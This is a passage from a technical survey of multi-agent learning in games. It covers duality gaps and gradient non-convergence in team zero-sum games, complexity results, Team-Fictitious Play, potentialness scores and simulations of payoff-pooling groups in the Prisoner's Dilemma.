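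Quadratic costs alone do not ensure convergence to an equilibrium. Etesami cites games that Mazumdar and colleagues constructed with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, in which policy gradient fails to converge even when it starts near the equilibrium.

### Two groups with opposed interests

Suppose that whatever one side gains, the other loses. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that, with one player on each side, it makes no difference who must commit to a strategy first, as long as players may randomise. In Matching Pennies, for example, a player can announce that it will choose by tossing a fair coin, and its opponent gains nothing from knowing this.

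The theorem fails for groups whose members randomise separately. In *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games*, Schulman and Vazirani (2019) give a game between two groups of k members, who each choose 0 or 1. If both groups are unanimous, the first group wins 1 from the second when their numbers match and loses 1 when they differ. If only one group is unanimous, it wins 1 from the other. If neither is, nobody wins.

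Suppose each group has two members, and the first group commits before the second chooses. If the first group's members can share a secret coin toss, they can both play 0 on heads and both play 1 on tails, and they break even. If they toss separate coins, they both play 0 only a quarter of the time. The second group can then play two 0s, which loses with probability 1/4 and wins with probability 3/4, for an average gain of 1/2. The first group can't do better by randomising separately in any other way. By symmetry, the second group loses 1/2 on average if it commits first, so its average payoff is 1 higher when it commits last.

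This difference is the duality gap. Schulman and Vazirani prove that, for groups of k members with two actions each and payoffs between −1 and 1, the largest possible gap is

2(1 − 2^(1−k))

The gap is 0 for single players, 1.5 for groups of three and 1.875 for groups of five. Larger groups lose more because separate coins are less likely to agree. If each group chose jointly, the gap would vanish because the group would act as one player.

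If all four players toss separate fair coins, nobody gains by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But it is not a team-Nash equilibrium, because a group that agreed to play two 0s would gain 1/2 on average.

### Why gradient methods spiral away

Change the game slightly, so that a group whose members disagree loses only 1/2 to a group whose members agree. Separate fair coins are now the only equilibrium. Write x₁ and x₂ for how far the probabilities of choosing 0 in the first group are above one half, and y₁ and y₂ for the same quantities in the second. The first group's expected payoff is

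(x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂) + x₁x₂ − y₁y₂

The first product is the contest between the groups. The other two terms reward groupmates for leaning the same way.

In gradient descent-ascent, all four players repeatedly adjust their probabilities in the direction that improves their own payoffs. With X for x₁ + x₂, Y for y₁ + y₂ and a learning rate of 0.1, one step gives

new X = 1.1X + 0.2Y
new Y = 1.1Y − 0.2X

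Play circles the equilibrium, getting about 12 per cent farther from it with each step until the probabilities reach their limits. The coefficient 0.2 comes from the contest and causes the circling. The extra 0.1 comes from groupmates following each other and pushes play outwards.

The extra-gradient method takes a trial step and then moves according to the slopes at that point. This would turn a slow outward spiral into an inward one if there were no terms for groupmates, but with those terms the distance from equilibrium still grows by about 10 per cent per step.

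In *Towards convergence to Nash equilibria in two-team zero-sum games*, Kalogiannis, Panageas and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2023) study a family of games with two players on each side. They prove that gradient descent-ascent, its optimistic version, optimistic multiplicative weights and the extra-gradient method all fail to converge in these games, even when they start near the equilibrium. But in another of the paper's examples, where one group of programs learns to imitate a data source and the other learns to detect the imitations, the optimistic and extra-gradient methods converge and only plain gradient descent-ascent fails.

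Their remedy uses an idea from control theory. Each player keeps a running estimate of where play is centred. A feedback term pulls the player's strategy towards that estimate, while the estimate slowly follows the strategy. Players still use only their own slopes and don't need to know the equilibrium in advance.

The proof requires that learning start near the equilibrium and that the feedback be neither too weak nor too strong. In the example above, the feedback must be between one and five times the distance from the estimate, provided the steps are small and the estimate moves slowly. Weaker feedback cannot overcome the outward push, while stronger feedback keeps the players so close to the estimate that both drift away together.

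### How hard it is to find an equilibrium

Computer scientists have asked whether a better algorithm could always find an equilibrium between opposed groups. Their answers use PPAD and CLS, two classes of search problems that always have a solution. One of the hardest problems in PPAD is finding a Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game. CLS is contained in PPAD, and its hardest problems include finding a point where gradient descent stops. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the hardest problems in either class.

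*Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) proved that finding an equilibrium is CLS-complete for a group facing a single adversary. An algorithm can reach an error of ε in time polynomial in 1/ε, but probably not in time polynomial in log(1/ε). It may therefore be practical to compute an equilibrium to three correct digits but not to thirty.

A similar result holds when play moves between states. *Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (2022) has the members of a group run independent policy gradient while the adversary plays a best response to each new set of policies. A linear programme then finds a policy for the adversary that completes the equilibrium. The running time is polynomial in the size of the game and in 1/ε. Having a single adversary matters because one player's best response is easy to compute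 when the others' policies are fixed.

Finding an equilibrium is harder when the adversary's side has a second player. In *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) prove that the problem is PPAD-complete for two groups of two, so it is as hard as in games with no opposed structure. Unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time, no algorithm can find an equilibrium to within an error of ε in time polynomial in 1/ε. Anagnostides and colleagues see this as an explanation for the failures that Kalogiannis and colleagues found. It is still unknown how hard the problem is when the allowed error is fixed and moderate.

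Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) took the main step in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*. In their problem, one side tries to raise a smooth function and the other tries to lower it, and the task is to find a point where neither can make progress by a small change. They build a function in which every such point gives a solution to one of two PPAD-hard problems. One of these is to find consistent values for a circuit of logic gates.

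Anagnostides and colleagues use squared differences such as (x − y)² in their construction. A single player cannot create a square, because its expected payoff is linear in its own probabilities, but two groupmates can. They hold copies x and x′ of one number, and their rivals hold copies y and y′ of another. The payoffs keep the copies nearly equal, so the product (x − y)(x′ − y′) approximates (x − y)².

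The same boundary appears in polymatrix games, where each player's payoff is the sum of separate two-player games with its neighbours. Suppose that neighbours in the same group always receive equal payoffs from their game, and neighbours in different groups receive opposite ones. Hollender, Maystre and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Complexity of Two-Team Polymatrix Games with Independent Adversaries*, show that, with two groups, such a game has the same equilibria as one in which all members of a group receive a common payoff. Results for these games now cover the main cases:

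| Groups in the polymatrix game | Finding an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Two groups, with no games inside either | Polynomial time, by linear programming |
| Two groups, with games inside only one | CLS-complete |
| Two groups, with games inside both | PPAD-complete |
| Three groups | PPAD-complete |

*The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* (2025) points out the easy case in the first row. Hollender and colleagues proved the result in the second row and gave a gradient algorithm whose running time grows with 1/ε². Yang Cai and Constantinos Daskalakis proved in 2011 that games with three groups are hard, but the case of two groups with games inside both stayed open until Anagnostides and colleagues settled it. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025) gave an intermediate result for groups of three, but it covered only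 equilibria with a particular symmetry. The difficulty comes from the common interests that pooling creates within groups, since opposition between groups is easy to handle by itself.

These are worst-case results, and many particular games are easy. They also rely on the conjecture that PPAD contains hard problems. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (2026) avoids that conjecture for algorithms that learn about a function only by querying its values and slopes. For some functions, every such algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in either 1/ε or the number of variables. The functions are more general than the payoffs of two groups.

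Finding the best equilibrium can be even harder. Bernhard von Stengel and Daphne Koller proved in 1997 that a group facing one adversary has a best strategy to announce, which is part of the group's best Nash equilibrium. Computing this strategy is NP-hard.

### Large groups in which no member matters much

Schulman and Vazirani's gap grows with group size because a single member who fails to coordinate with the others spoils the group's result. Large groups do better when each member has only a small effect. Jeloka, Guan and Tsiotras (2025), in *Learning Large-Scale Competitive Team Behaviors with Mean-Field Interactions*, study two opposed groups whose rewards depend only on the share of each group in each state. Each agent knows its own state and these shares.

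If all members of a group follow the same policy, the group's guaranteed payoff falls by at most an amount proportional to 1/√N, where N is the size of the smaller group. Quadrupling both groups halves this limit. A program can therefore learn one policy per group instead of thousands. Even with infinitely many agents, the order in which the groups commit may matter unless the rewards and dynamics meet further conditions. Jeloka and colleagues also prove that policy gradients from a finite simulation approach those of an infinite population, but that does not prove that the learners reach an equilibrium.

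### Team-Fictitious Play for several groups

A population of several groups with no special structure is as hard to analyse as any other game. Learning theorists often aim instead for low regret, which means that an agent could not have done much better on average with a fixed alternative. In repeated games, agents with low regret need not approach a Nash equilibrium. In Markov games with a fixed number of steps, achieving low regret through independent learning is PPAD-hard, so even low regret can be out of reach. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) attributes the hardness result to Foster and colleagues (2023).

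Donmez and colleagues obtain a positive result by restricting the payoffs. In their games, the members of each group play a potential game among themselves whatever the other groups do, and the groups' potentials sum to zero. Each group's potential must also split into parts that each involve only one other group. The simplest case is two opposed groups, each with a payoff common to its members.

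A group's pooled payoff can serve as its potential, but the potentials of all the groups must sum to zero. If the groups' total payoffs sum to zero but the groups differ in size, their average payoffs per member do not sum to zero. Paying each member the group's total restores the condition, and so does dividing τ by the group's size while still paying the average.

Their learning rule, Team-Fictitious Play, combines fictitious play between groups with log-linear learning inside them. Each round has these steps:

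1. Each group picks one member at random to reconsider. The other members repeat their last actions.
2. That member calculates the expected payoff of each of its actions. It assumes that its groupmates will repeat their last actions and that every other group will choose joint actions with the frequencies observed so far.
3. It chooses an action with probability proportional to e^(payoff / τ).
4. Everybody observes the actions and updates the frequencies for the other groups.

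In the last step, the belief π about a group moves towards its latest joint action a:

π ← π + α(a − π)

With α = 1/(k + 1) in round k, starting from round 0, the belief is the plain average of past play.

Repeating old actions, which the paper calls inertia, stops groupmates from miscoordinating by switching at the same time, as two players in a coordination game can. The noise in step 3 lets a group leave a person-by-person optimum. Because the beliefs about rivals change more and more slowly, a group has time to find a good joint response to them before they change much.

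The beliefs are also about joint actions. In the game with separate coins, both members of a group can play 0 half the time and 1 the other half without sharing a coin, because each reacts to what the other last did. A rival who recorded each member's frequencies separately would see each playing 0 and 1 equally often and miss the coordination.

The theorem measures how much each group could gain by changing its whole joint strategy, given the average play of the others, and adds these gains up. This total, the team-Nash gap, eventually stays at or below

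τ log|A|

up to an error that vanishes, where |A| counts the combinations of all agents' actions. In a variant that needs no coordination over who reconsiders, each member does so independently with probability δ. This adds another error, which disappears as δ goes to zero.

The proof divides time into blocks and analyses each block as if beliefs stayed fixed. With beliefs fixed, a group's behaviour approaches the long-run pattern of log-linear learning. The groups then act almost like single players using a noisy form of fictitious play, which converges in zero-sum games between pairs of players.

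The error bound grows with the number of agents. With two actions per agent and τ at 0.1, each agent adds about 0.07, so the bound is 0.55 for eight agents and 2.1 for 30. If payoffs are averages between −1 and 1, a bound of 2.1 guarantees very little. A lower τ tightens the bound but makes it harder for the agents to leave a poor outcome, as the wait of 44,000 revisions showed. The theorem gives no rate of convergence.

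The guarantee also concerns averages. A group that mostly repeats its last action is predictable from one round to the next, so a rival that reacted to the last round instead of the long-run average could exploit it. The guarantee applies when all groups use the same rule or when a group's rivals keep their strategies fixed.

Donmez and colleagues tested the rule on games with two groups of four agents and three groups of three, with ten trials per experiment. The groups came close to a team-Nash equilibrium, while ordinary noisy fictitious play and multiplicative weights did not. Groups that acted as a single player converged fastest, followed by groups of two coordinated pairs, and groups of four separate learners were slowest. Lower temperatures led to smaller final gaps from equilibrium.

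The rule also worked in some games that the theorem does not cover. The gap shrank in a game with random payoffs between a group of three and a single agent with two actions. The four-driver traffic game, which has no stable outcome without randomisation, has the same form, with three drivers against one who chooses between two roads. Average play might therefore settle there too, although the drivers would keep changing their choices. A version of the rule for Markov games brought the gap close to zero in a test with two groups of two agents, two states and ten steps.

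### Members with private types

Two of these results cover players who act on private information, but both need an exact or approximate potential. Plank and Zhang's players see only their own states, while Jordan and Kamgarpour's receive noisy observations of their own states and never see the others' observations or actions. The best action may depend on everything a player has seen, but Jordan and Kamgarpour's algorithm keeps only a window of recent observations and actions. If older information quickly loses relevance and the players visit the possible histories often enough, they reach an approximate equilibrium. The time and data required grow slightly faster than a polynomial, but not exponentially with the number of players.

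A type is a simple example of such a state, and its owner observes it exactly. The problem in which each of two members may or may not be able to do a job therefore fits this model, as a single group acting for one step. Every equilibrium of that problem gives a payoff of 1/2, the most that members can get without sharing their types, so learners could stop at the first equilibrium they found without reducing their payoff. But the model draws the players' initial states independently, which excludes correlated types, such as the bidders' values in the auction.

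There appears to be no published proof that several pooled groups with private types learn to reach an equilibrium. In theory, combining two results covers one case, that of two groups with exactly opposed payoffs. If each possible type of each member counts as a separate player, much as Yuan and colleagues treat the types of whole groups, then the expected pooled payoff is a potential within each group, and the two groups' expected payoffs still sum to zero. Team-Fictitious Play would therefore bring these players near a team-Nash equilibrium.

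But the theorem assumes that every player chooses an action in every round and that the others see it. A real member has only one type at a time, and nobody sees what it would have done with a different type. So the combined result fits a program that simulates all the types better than agents who learn by playing.

| Structure | Learning rule | Guarantee | Information assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
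| One group, or any potential game | Fictitious play | Average play reaches an equilibrium, possibly a poor one | Own payoff function and everyone's past actions |
| One group, or any potential game | Log-linear learning | Long-run average of the potential within τ log\|A\| of its maximum | Own payoff function and the others' last actions |
| Markov potential game | Independent policy gradient | Within ε of an equilibrium in some round, after about 1/ε² steps with exact slopes | The state, and exact or sampled slopes |
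| Markov α-potential game | Natural policy gradient of Etesami | Average gap shrinks like T^(−1/4), or T^(−2/15) online, down to a fixed error | The state and own costs |
| Potential game with private observations and separate dynamics | Windowed learning of Jordan and Kamgarpour | Approximate equilibrium in slightly more than polynomial time | Own observations, actions and rewards |
| Group against one adversary, with changing states | Policy gradient for the group, best responses for the adversary | Approximate equilibrium in time polynomial in 1/ε | The state, slopes and the adversary's best response |
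| Two opposed groups of two or more | Gradient descent-ascent and its variants | None in general; the feedback method of Kalogiannis and colleagues converges from nearby under conditions | Exact slopes |
| Several groups with potentials that sum to zero | Team-Fictitious Play | Average joint play within τ log\|A\| of a team-Nash equilibrium, with no rate | Own payoff function and all groups' past joint actions |

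## Computer measurements of how close games are to potential games

Most games have no exact potential, and pooling payoffs within separate groups can remove the potential from a game that had one, but learning often converges anyway. In *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025) scored many games by how close each is to a potential game, then ran a learning algorithm on them. None of their games has groups that pool payoffs, but the score applies to any finite game.

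### Splitting a game into two parts

The score relies on a decomposition that Candogan, Menache, Ozdaglar and Parrilo published in 2011. It starts from a list of every move in which one player changes its action, with the mover's gain. The potential part is the closest match to these gains, by total squared error, that a single function can provide. The harmonic part is the remainder. At every outcome, its gains leading in equal its gains leading out, so they can only form loops. *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (2025) explains that in a harmonic game, whenever one player is inclined to move towards an outcome, others are inclined to move away from it.

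In a two-by-two game the four outcomes form one loop, and the harmonic part of each gain is the average gain around it. Take the modified Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the second player earns 2 from mutual defection. Its gains sum to 1, so the average is 0.25:

| Move | Gain | Harmonic part | Potential part |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player defects | +1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Second player defects | +2 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
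| First player goes back to cooperating | −1 | 0.25 | −1.25 |
| Second player goes back to cooperating | −1 | 0.25 | −1.25 |

The size of each part is the square root of its sum of squares, which gives 2.60 for the potential part and 0.50 for the harmonic part. The score, which Bichler and colleagues call potentialness, is

size of potential part / (size of potential part + size of harmonic part)

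Here it is 2.60 / 3.10, or 0.84. An exact potential game scores 1, and a purely harmonic game such as Matching Pennies scores 0.

### Random games

Bichler and colleagues generated a million games for each combination of player and action numbers they tested, with up to 10 players and up to 24 actions. They drew every payoff independently between 0 and 1.

The learning rule was online mirror descent, which here adjusts each player's probabilities the same way as natural policy gradient. Each player began with equal probabilities for all actions, and all players updated at once. A run counted as converged if, within 2,000 steps, no player could raise its payoff by more than about one part in 100 million. The rule can settle only at a strict pure equilibrium, where any player who switches alone gets a lower payoff, so the convergence figures cover only games that have one.

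Games with scores below 0.4 rarely converged, and games with scores above 0.6 mostly did. The pattern was the same on average when each game was run from 25 random starting points, but games with similar scores differed widely in how many of those starts led to an equilibrium. Games with higher scores were also more likely to have a strict pure equilibrium.

The average score fell as games gained players or actions, and the scores bunched more tightly around it. A count of free numbers explains why. With n players and k actions each, a potential has kⁿ − 1 free numbers, while the players' gains have n(k − 1)kⁿ⁻¹. Independent payoffs spread the squared gains evenly over all these directions on average, so the potential part's share is the first number divided by the second:

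| Players | Actions each | Potential part's average share of squared gains | Typical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 75% | 0.63 |
| 2 | 24 | 52% | 0.51 |
| 4 | 2 | 47% | 0.48 |
| 10 | 2 | 20% | 0.33 |

The decline therefore comes from drawing each player's payoffs independently. A single pooled group scores 1 however large it is.

### Auctions and private types

Bichler and colleagues also scored auctions and contests between two players who know each other's values. The all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder wins but everybody pays their bid, scored lowest. Learning failed in it but succeeded in first-price and second-price auctions.

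In a version with four possible bids, the best replies form a cycle. Both bidders value the prize at 1, can bid 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9, and toss a coin if they tie. The best reply to 0 is 0.3, to 0.3 is 0.6, to 0.6 is 0.9, and to 0.9 is 0. The game's score is 0.24. Against a rival who bids at random, raising a bid by one step adds 0.25 to the chance of winning and costs 0.3, so a bidder has little reason to prefer high or low bids overall. The incentives depend almost entirely on who outbids whom, and one bidder's gain from outbidding is the other's loss.

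The researchers then gave the bidders private types. Each bidder's value was drawn independently from equally spaced numbers up to 1, so with two types it was 0.5 or 1. They converted each auction into an ordinary game in which each action is a bidding rule that sets one bid for each value. The number of rules grows so fast that they stopped at two players with four types and four bids each. They also kept only non-decreasing rules, in which a higher value never leads to a lower bid, which cut the rules per player from 256 to 35 in the largest case.

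The score rose with the number of types in all five auctions and contests, most in the all-pay auction, where learning now converged to a pure Bayesian Nash equilibrium. With two types, each bidder in equilibrium bids 0 if the prize is worth 0.5 to them and 0.3 if it is worth 1. A bidder with the higher value wins three times in four and earns 0.45 on average. Bidding 0.6 would always win but earn only 0.40. Private values weaken the incentive to outbid because the rival bids 0 half the time.

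The restriction to non-decreasing rules doesn't explain the rise. With two types, the all-pay auction scores 0.56 under the restriction and 0.60 without it. The scores for all rules are:

| Types per bidder | Rules per bidder | Score | Pure equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.24 | No |
| 2 | 16 | 0.60 | Yes |
| 3 | 64 | 0.70 | No |
| 4 | 256 | 0.76 | Yes |

With three types, the score is higher than with two, but the best replies cycle through four rules and online mirror descent has no point to converge to. The equilibrium depends on how the values line up with the available bids, which the score doesn't measure.

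Part of the rise also comes from a lower average prize value, not from privacy. Adding a second type lowers that average from 1 to 0.75, and an auction in which both bidders are known to value the prize at 0.75 already scores 0.49. But that auction has no pure equilibrium, so the equilibrium with two types does depend on the values being private.

### When everybody responds at once

*Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb, 2025) studies a cruder rule, under which all players switch at once to their best replies to the last round. Each outcome of these games has an independent random value that every player receives, so the players are like a single pooled group whose members choose separately.

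They proved that two players with enough actions almost always end up alternating between two outcomes, neither of which is an equilibrium. With 95 per cent probability, the players start alternating within about ten rounds. Each player responds to the other's previous move, so play consists of two interleaved chains of improvements, and each chain stops at its own equilibrium. If the chains stop at (a, b′) and (a′, b), the players alternate between (a, b) and (a′, b′).

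The chains usually stop at different equilibria because there are so many. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang, 2026) shows that a game between two players with k actions each and a common random payoff has k²/(2k − 1) equilibria on average, or about 25 for 50 actions. With independent payoffs the average is one, and players who take turns can also get stuck in loops whose greatest length grows like √k. A shared payoff removes those loops but leaves many equilibria, most of them worse than the best outcome.

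In simulations with three or four players, the simultaneous rule nearly always reached an equilibrium, but Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues have no proof for these cases. They suggest that a little randomness in the replies would also stop two players from alternating.

The simulations of games near potential games used 10,000 two-player games and 1,000 three-player games, with 50 actions per player. The players' payoffs were drawn from normal distributions with a correlation between 0 and 1. The results for potential games also held when the correlation was high. Two players reached the alternating pattern at least 90 per cent of the time once the correlation was 0.9. With 500 actions per player, a correlation of 0.75 was enough. Three players typically reached an equilibrium in under 100 rounds at correlations of 0.9 or more. For games of these sizes, a correlation of 0.9 corresponds to a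 potentialness of about 0.8.

The team also compared the rule with a policy gradient method in three-player games. The gradient method took roughly a thousand times as long to converge, often needing several thousand steps. It reached slightly better equilibria, but players earned less while learning. The comparison somewhat favours best responses, because players using them know their own payoffs exactly and see everyone's actions.

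### What a score cannot guarantee

Sampling shows how a chosen learning rule typically behaves in games drawn from a chosen distribution. It doesn't guarantee anything about a particular game, and real games are seldom random draws.

*Priority Coordination Games* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) studies vehicles that announce priority levels at a junction. In the smallest case, two vehicles each announce high or low, the higher goes first, and vehicle 0 wins ties. Going first is worth 1. The gains around the loop are +1, +1, 0 and 0, so the two parts are equal in size and the score is 0.5. Improving moves still always end, because a vehicle can gain only by raising its level. If announcing high reduces a vehicle's payoff by 0.01, the gains become 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 and 0.01. Some vehicle can then always gain by changing its level, so there is no pure equilibrium, yet the score only falls to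 0.495.

Circling also depends on the learning rule. In *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games*, Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) prove that a family of "optimistic" rules, which use recent feedback to predict the next payoffs, converges to an equilibrium in harmonic games under a mild condition. The error falls at least as fast as if it shrank by a fixed percentage each step. They also prove that the ordinary versions of these rules move away from equilibrium in harmonic games made up of two-player contests.

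Pooling can raise the score while making learning worse. In the previous section's game between two opposed pairs, the terms that reward groupmates for leaning the same way raise the score from 0 to 0.41 but make the extra-gradient method spiral away from the equilibrium.

### Measuring the effect of pooling

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the score before and after pooling. In a simple experiment, researchers would draw a set of games, score each one, replace every player's payoff with their group's average, and score the games again. They would run the same learning rule on both versions from the same starting points, and record whether the learning settled and how much the players earned in total. Changing group sizes while keeping the number of players fixed would separate the effect of group size from the effect of adding players.

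For small games, the answer can be worked out by hand. The table covers four players with two actions each, who choose separately and receive their group's average. The random games have independent payoffs, and the traffic game is the one with four drivers and two identical roads:

| Groups | Typical score, random games | Score, traffic game |
|---|---|---|
| Four single players | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| One pair and two single players | 0.51 | 0.73 |
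| Two pairs | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Three players and one single player | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| One group of four | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Pooling raises the typical score in random games, where the players' payoffs start out unrelated. In the traffic game the score starts at its maximum, so pooling can only lower it or leave it unchanged. Sampling only random games would therefore miss the harm pooling can do. The traffic game with a group of three also has no pure equilibrium, even though its score of 0.61 is in the range where random games with a strict pure equilibrium mostly converged.

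The experimenters would have to report how they scale payoffs. In the traffic game, the score rises from 0.61 to 0.78 if the group of three receives its total payoff instead of its average, although every player's best replies stay the same. Private types would limit group size because they multiply the number of joint bidding rules. A pair of bidders who know each other's types, with two types and four bids each, has 16⁴ = 65,536 joint rules, compared with 35 rules per player in the largest auction that Bichler and colleagues scored.

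## Simulations of pooled groups in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, pooling payoffs gives agents a reason to cooperate within their group but not with anyone else. In the 2022 experiment that started this line of work, Radke and colleagues placed 30 learning agents in groups that pooled payoffs, and the agents often cooperated with everyone. All of them do better this way than in the game's only equilibrium, but it is still uncertain why they cooperated so widely.

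### Thirty agents in equal groups

A player who cooperates loses c, and the other player gains b. Radke and colleagues set c to 1 and b to 2, 5 or 10. They divided the agents into groups of equal size in eight ways, from one group of 30 to 30 groups of one.

In each episode, every agent meets a counterpart, who is equally likely to come from any of the groups. With five groups of six, an agent meets a groupmate one time in five. The agent sees the counterpart's group but not its identity. It then cooperates or defects, and receives its group's average payoff for that episode. It never observes the counterpart's action.

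The agents are independent learners that use deep Q-learning, in which a neural network replaces the table of estimates Q(s, a). The state s is the counterpart's group. Each agent's network has one input for each group, two hidden layers of 200 units and one output for each action. After every episode, the agent trains its network on a random batch of 32 encounters from its memory. The researchers ran each set-up five times, for a million episodes each time.

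Agents in groups of one failed to cooperate. In five groups of six, agents learned to cooperate with groupmates almost at once. When the benefit b was 2, they defected on outsiders, but when b was 5, they cooperated with outsiders as well. Agents also cooperated with both groupmates and outsiders at b = 5 and b = 10 in every other division with more than one group and more than one member per group. All of these populations earned about as much as the single group of 30, or nearly 4 per encounter at b = 5. Five groups of six that cooperated only with groupmates would have earned 0.8.

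*The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2022) reports a follow-up experiment that found the same behaviour among 25 agents in five groups, with b = 5 and c = 1. Radke's doctoral thesis, *The Impact of Teams in Multiagent Systems* (2023), adds that only one of the 125 agents across five runs learned to defect on outsiders. The others kept cooperating despite the defector.

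### Two conditions for cooperation

To work out what the agents ought to do, Radke and colleagues consider an agent that must choose before it knows its counterpart's group. It meets a groupmate with probability ν. As in the pooled game between two players, cooperating with a groupmate adds (b − c)/2 whatever the groupmate does. Cooperating with an outsider costs c. On average, cooperating pays if

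ν(b − c)/2 ≥ (1 − ν)c

which simplifies to

ν ≥ 2c / (b + c)

With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, an agent should cooperate if at least a third of its encounters are with groupmates.

This derivation splits the gain from helping a groupmate between two agents, but charges the full cost of helping an outsider to one. The reward that the agents actually receive averages all payoffs over all m members of the group, including those costs. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, applies that average to every encounter. Cooperating with a groupmate raises the group's total by b − c, and so raises the pooled payoff by (b − c)/m. Cooperating with an outsider lowers the pooled payoff by c/m. On average, cooperating pays if

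ν(b − c)/m ≥ (1 − ν)c/m

The m cancels, which leaves

νb ≥ c

With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, the agent now needs to meet groupmates only a fifth of the time.

This condition has the form of Hamilton's rule in evolutionary biology, which William Hamilton published in 1964. The rule is that a tendency to help others can spread if the benefit to the recipient, multiplied by the recipient's genetic relatedness to the helper, exceeds the loss to the helper. In the pooled groups, the chance of meeting a groupmate takes the place of relatedness. *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adapts the rule to machines differently, replacing reproductive success with the rate at which an agent completes its tasks and defining relatedness by the agents' tasks and goals.

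The two conditions often disagree about the set-ups in the experiment:

| Groups | Chance of meeting a groupmate | b = 5, published condition | b = 5, averaging over the group | b = 10, published condition | b = 10, averaging over the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 groups of 15 | 0.50 | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| 3 groups of 10 | 0.33 | tie | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
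| 5 groups of 6 | 0.20 | defect | tie | cooperate | cooperate |
| 6 groups of 5 | 0.17 | defect | defect | defect | cooperate |
| 10 groups of 3 | 0.10 | defect | defect | defect | tie |
| 15 groups of 2 | 0.07 | defect | defect | defect | defect |

Radke and colleagues count ties as favouring cooperation and report that defection is the better choice in seven of these 12 cases. Averaging over the group reduces that to four. The agents cooperated in all 12, which is less surprising than it seems from the published count. But the second condition doesn't explain their behaviour either.

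The follow-up experiment varied the chance of meeting a groupmate directly, using values of 0.06, 0.2 and 0.5 and costs of 1, 2 and 3, with b fixed at 5. Agents that cared only about their group's reward learned to cooperate in five of the nine combinations. The published condition favours cooperation in only one of the nine, and the condition based on averaging over the group favours it in three, including a tie. At least two combinations therefore produced cooperation that neither condition predicts.

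### Why agents gain by defecting on outsiders

The agents in the experiment see their counterpart's group before they act, whereas both conditions describe an agent that chooses without knowing it. The agents in the experiment can therefore cooperate with groupmates and defect on everyone else. Cooperating with a recognised outsider lowers the pooled payoff by c/m, whatever anyone else does and however often groupmates meet, so an agent that recognises outsiders should defect on them in all 12 cases.

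The rule "cooperate with groupmates, defect on outsiders" is thus the only equilibrium of a single round. A single controller choosing for the whole group would follow it too, because each act of cooperation with an outsider lowers the group's payoff by c. The game has an exact potential, since each choice changes the pooled payoff by a fixed amount. Independent policy gradient with small steps and exact gradients would therefore lead agents to defect on outsiders. The deep Q-learners instead settled on an outcome that isn't an equilibrium but is better for everybody than the equilibrium.

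These agents cannot reciprocate, which is how cooperation in repeated games is usually explained, because they see only a group number and not what others did earlier. They therefore treat a group that has just defected the same way as one that has just cooperated. They could change their behaviour by relearning, but defecting on outsiders gives them a higher payoff whether or not the outsiders cooperate.

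The effect of the benefit b is also puzzling. In a group of six, cooperating with an outsider lowers each member's payoff by 1/6, whether b is 2, 5 or 10. An agent that weighed its own choices correctly would ignore b in these encounters, yet the agents in five groups of six defected on outsiders when b was 2 and cooperated when it was 5.

### A cost diluted by pooling

One possibility is that pooling makes the loss from cooperating with an outsider too small for the agents to detect. In a group of 15, each member bears only 1/15 of that loss.

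But an agent that can't detect the cost has no reason to prefer cooperation either, so it should act more or less at random. This happened in very large groups. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023) ran the game with b = 5 and c = 1. They varied the group size, and agents met groupmates only about 3 per cent of the time. They did 20 runs of each set-up, but describe the number of agents inconsistently. In groups of 30, agents had nearly equal estimates for the two actions and earned about 2 on average, as they would from random play. In groups of two, where pooling dilutes the cost least, they cooperated widely and earned far more.

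The large groups' behaviour is consistent with the success of the single group of 30 in the first experiment. In that group, every encounter was with a groupmate, and cooperating raised the pooled payoff by 4/30. When a member of a group of 30 cooperates with an outsider, the pooled payoff falls by only 1/30.

Researchers could test for dilution by paying each member the group's total instead of its average. Cooperating with an outsider would again lower a member's payoff by 1, while the best choice in every encounter would stay the same. If agents still cooperated with outsiders, a small loss couldn't be the reason.

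### Noisy credit

Credit assignment offers another explanation. An agent that sees only the pooled payoff may need many attempts to discover that defecting on outsiders pays.

A rough calculation shows how many. Suppose every member of a group meets one outsider per episode, and everybody except the learning agent cooperates half the time. The agent compares its average reward after cooperating with its average reward after defecting, and wants the true difference to be twice the standard error. It then has to try each action about

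2[mb² + (m − 1)c²] / c²

times. With c at 1, this gives:

| Members | b = 2 | b = 5 | b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50 | 200 |
| 2 | 18 | 102 | 402 |
| 6 | 58 | 310 | 1,210 |
| 15 | 148 | 778 | 3,028 |

The numbers rise with b, which fits the finding that agents in groups of six defected on outsiders only at the lowest benefit, but they don't fit other findings. Single agents with a benefit of 10 need about 200 attempts and pairs with a benefit of 5 need about 102, yet the single agents failed to cooperate while the pairs cooperated with everybody.

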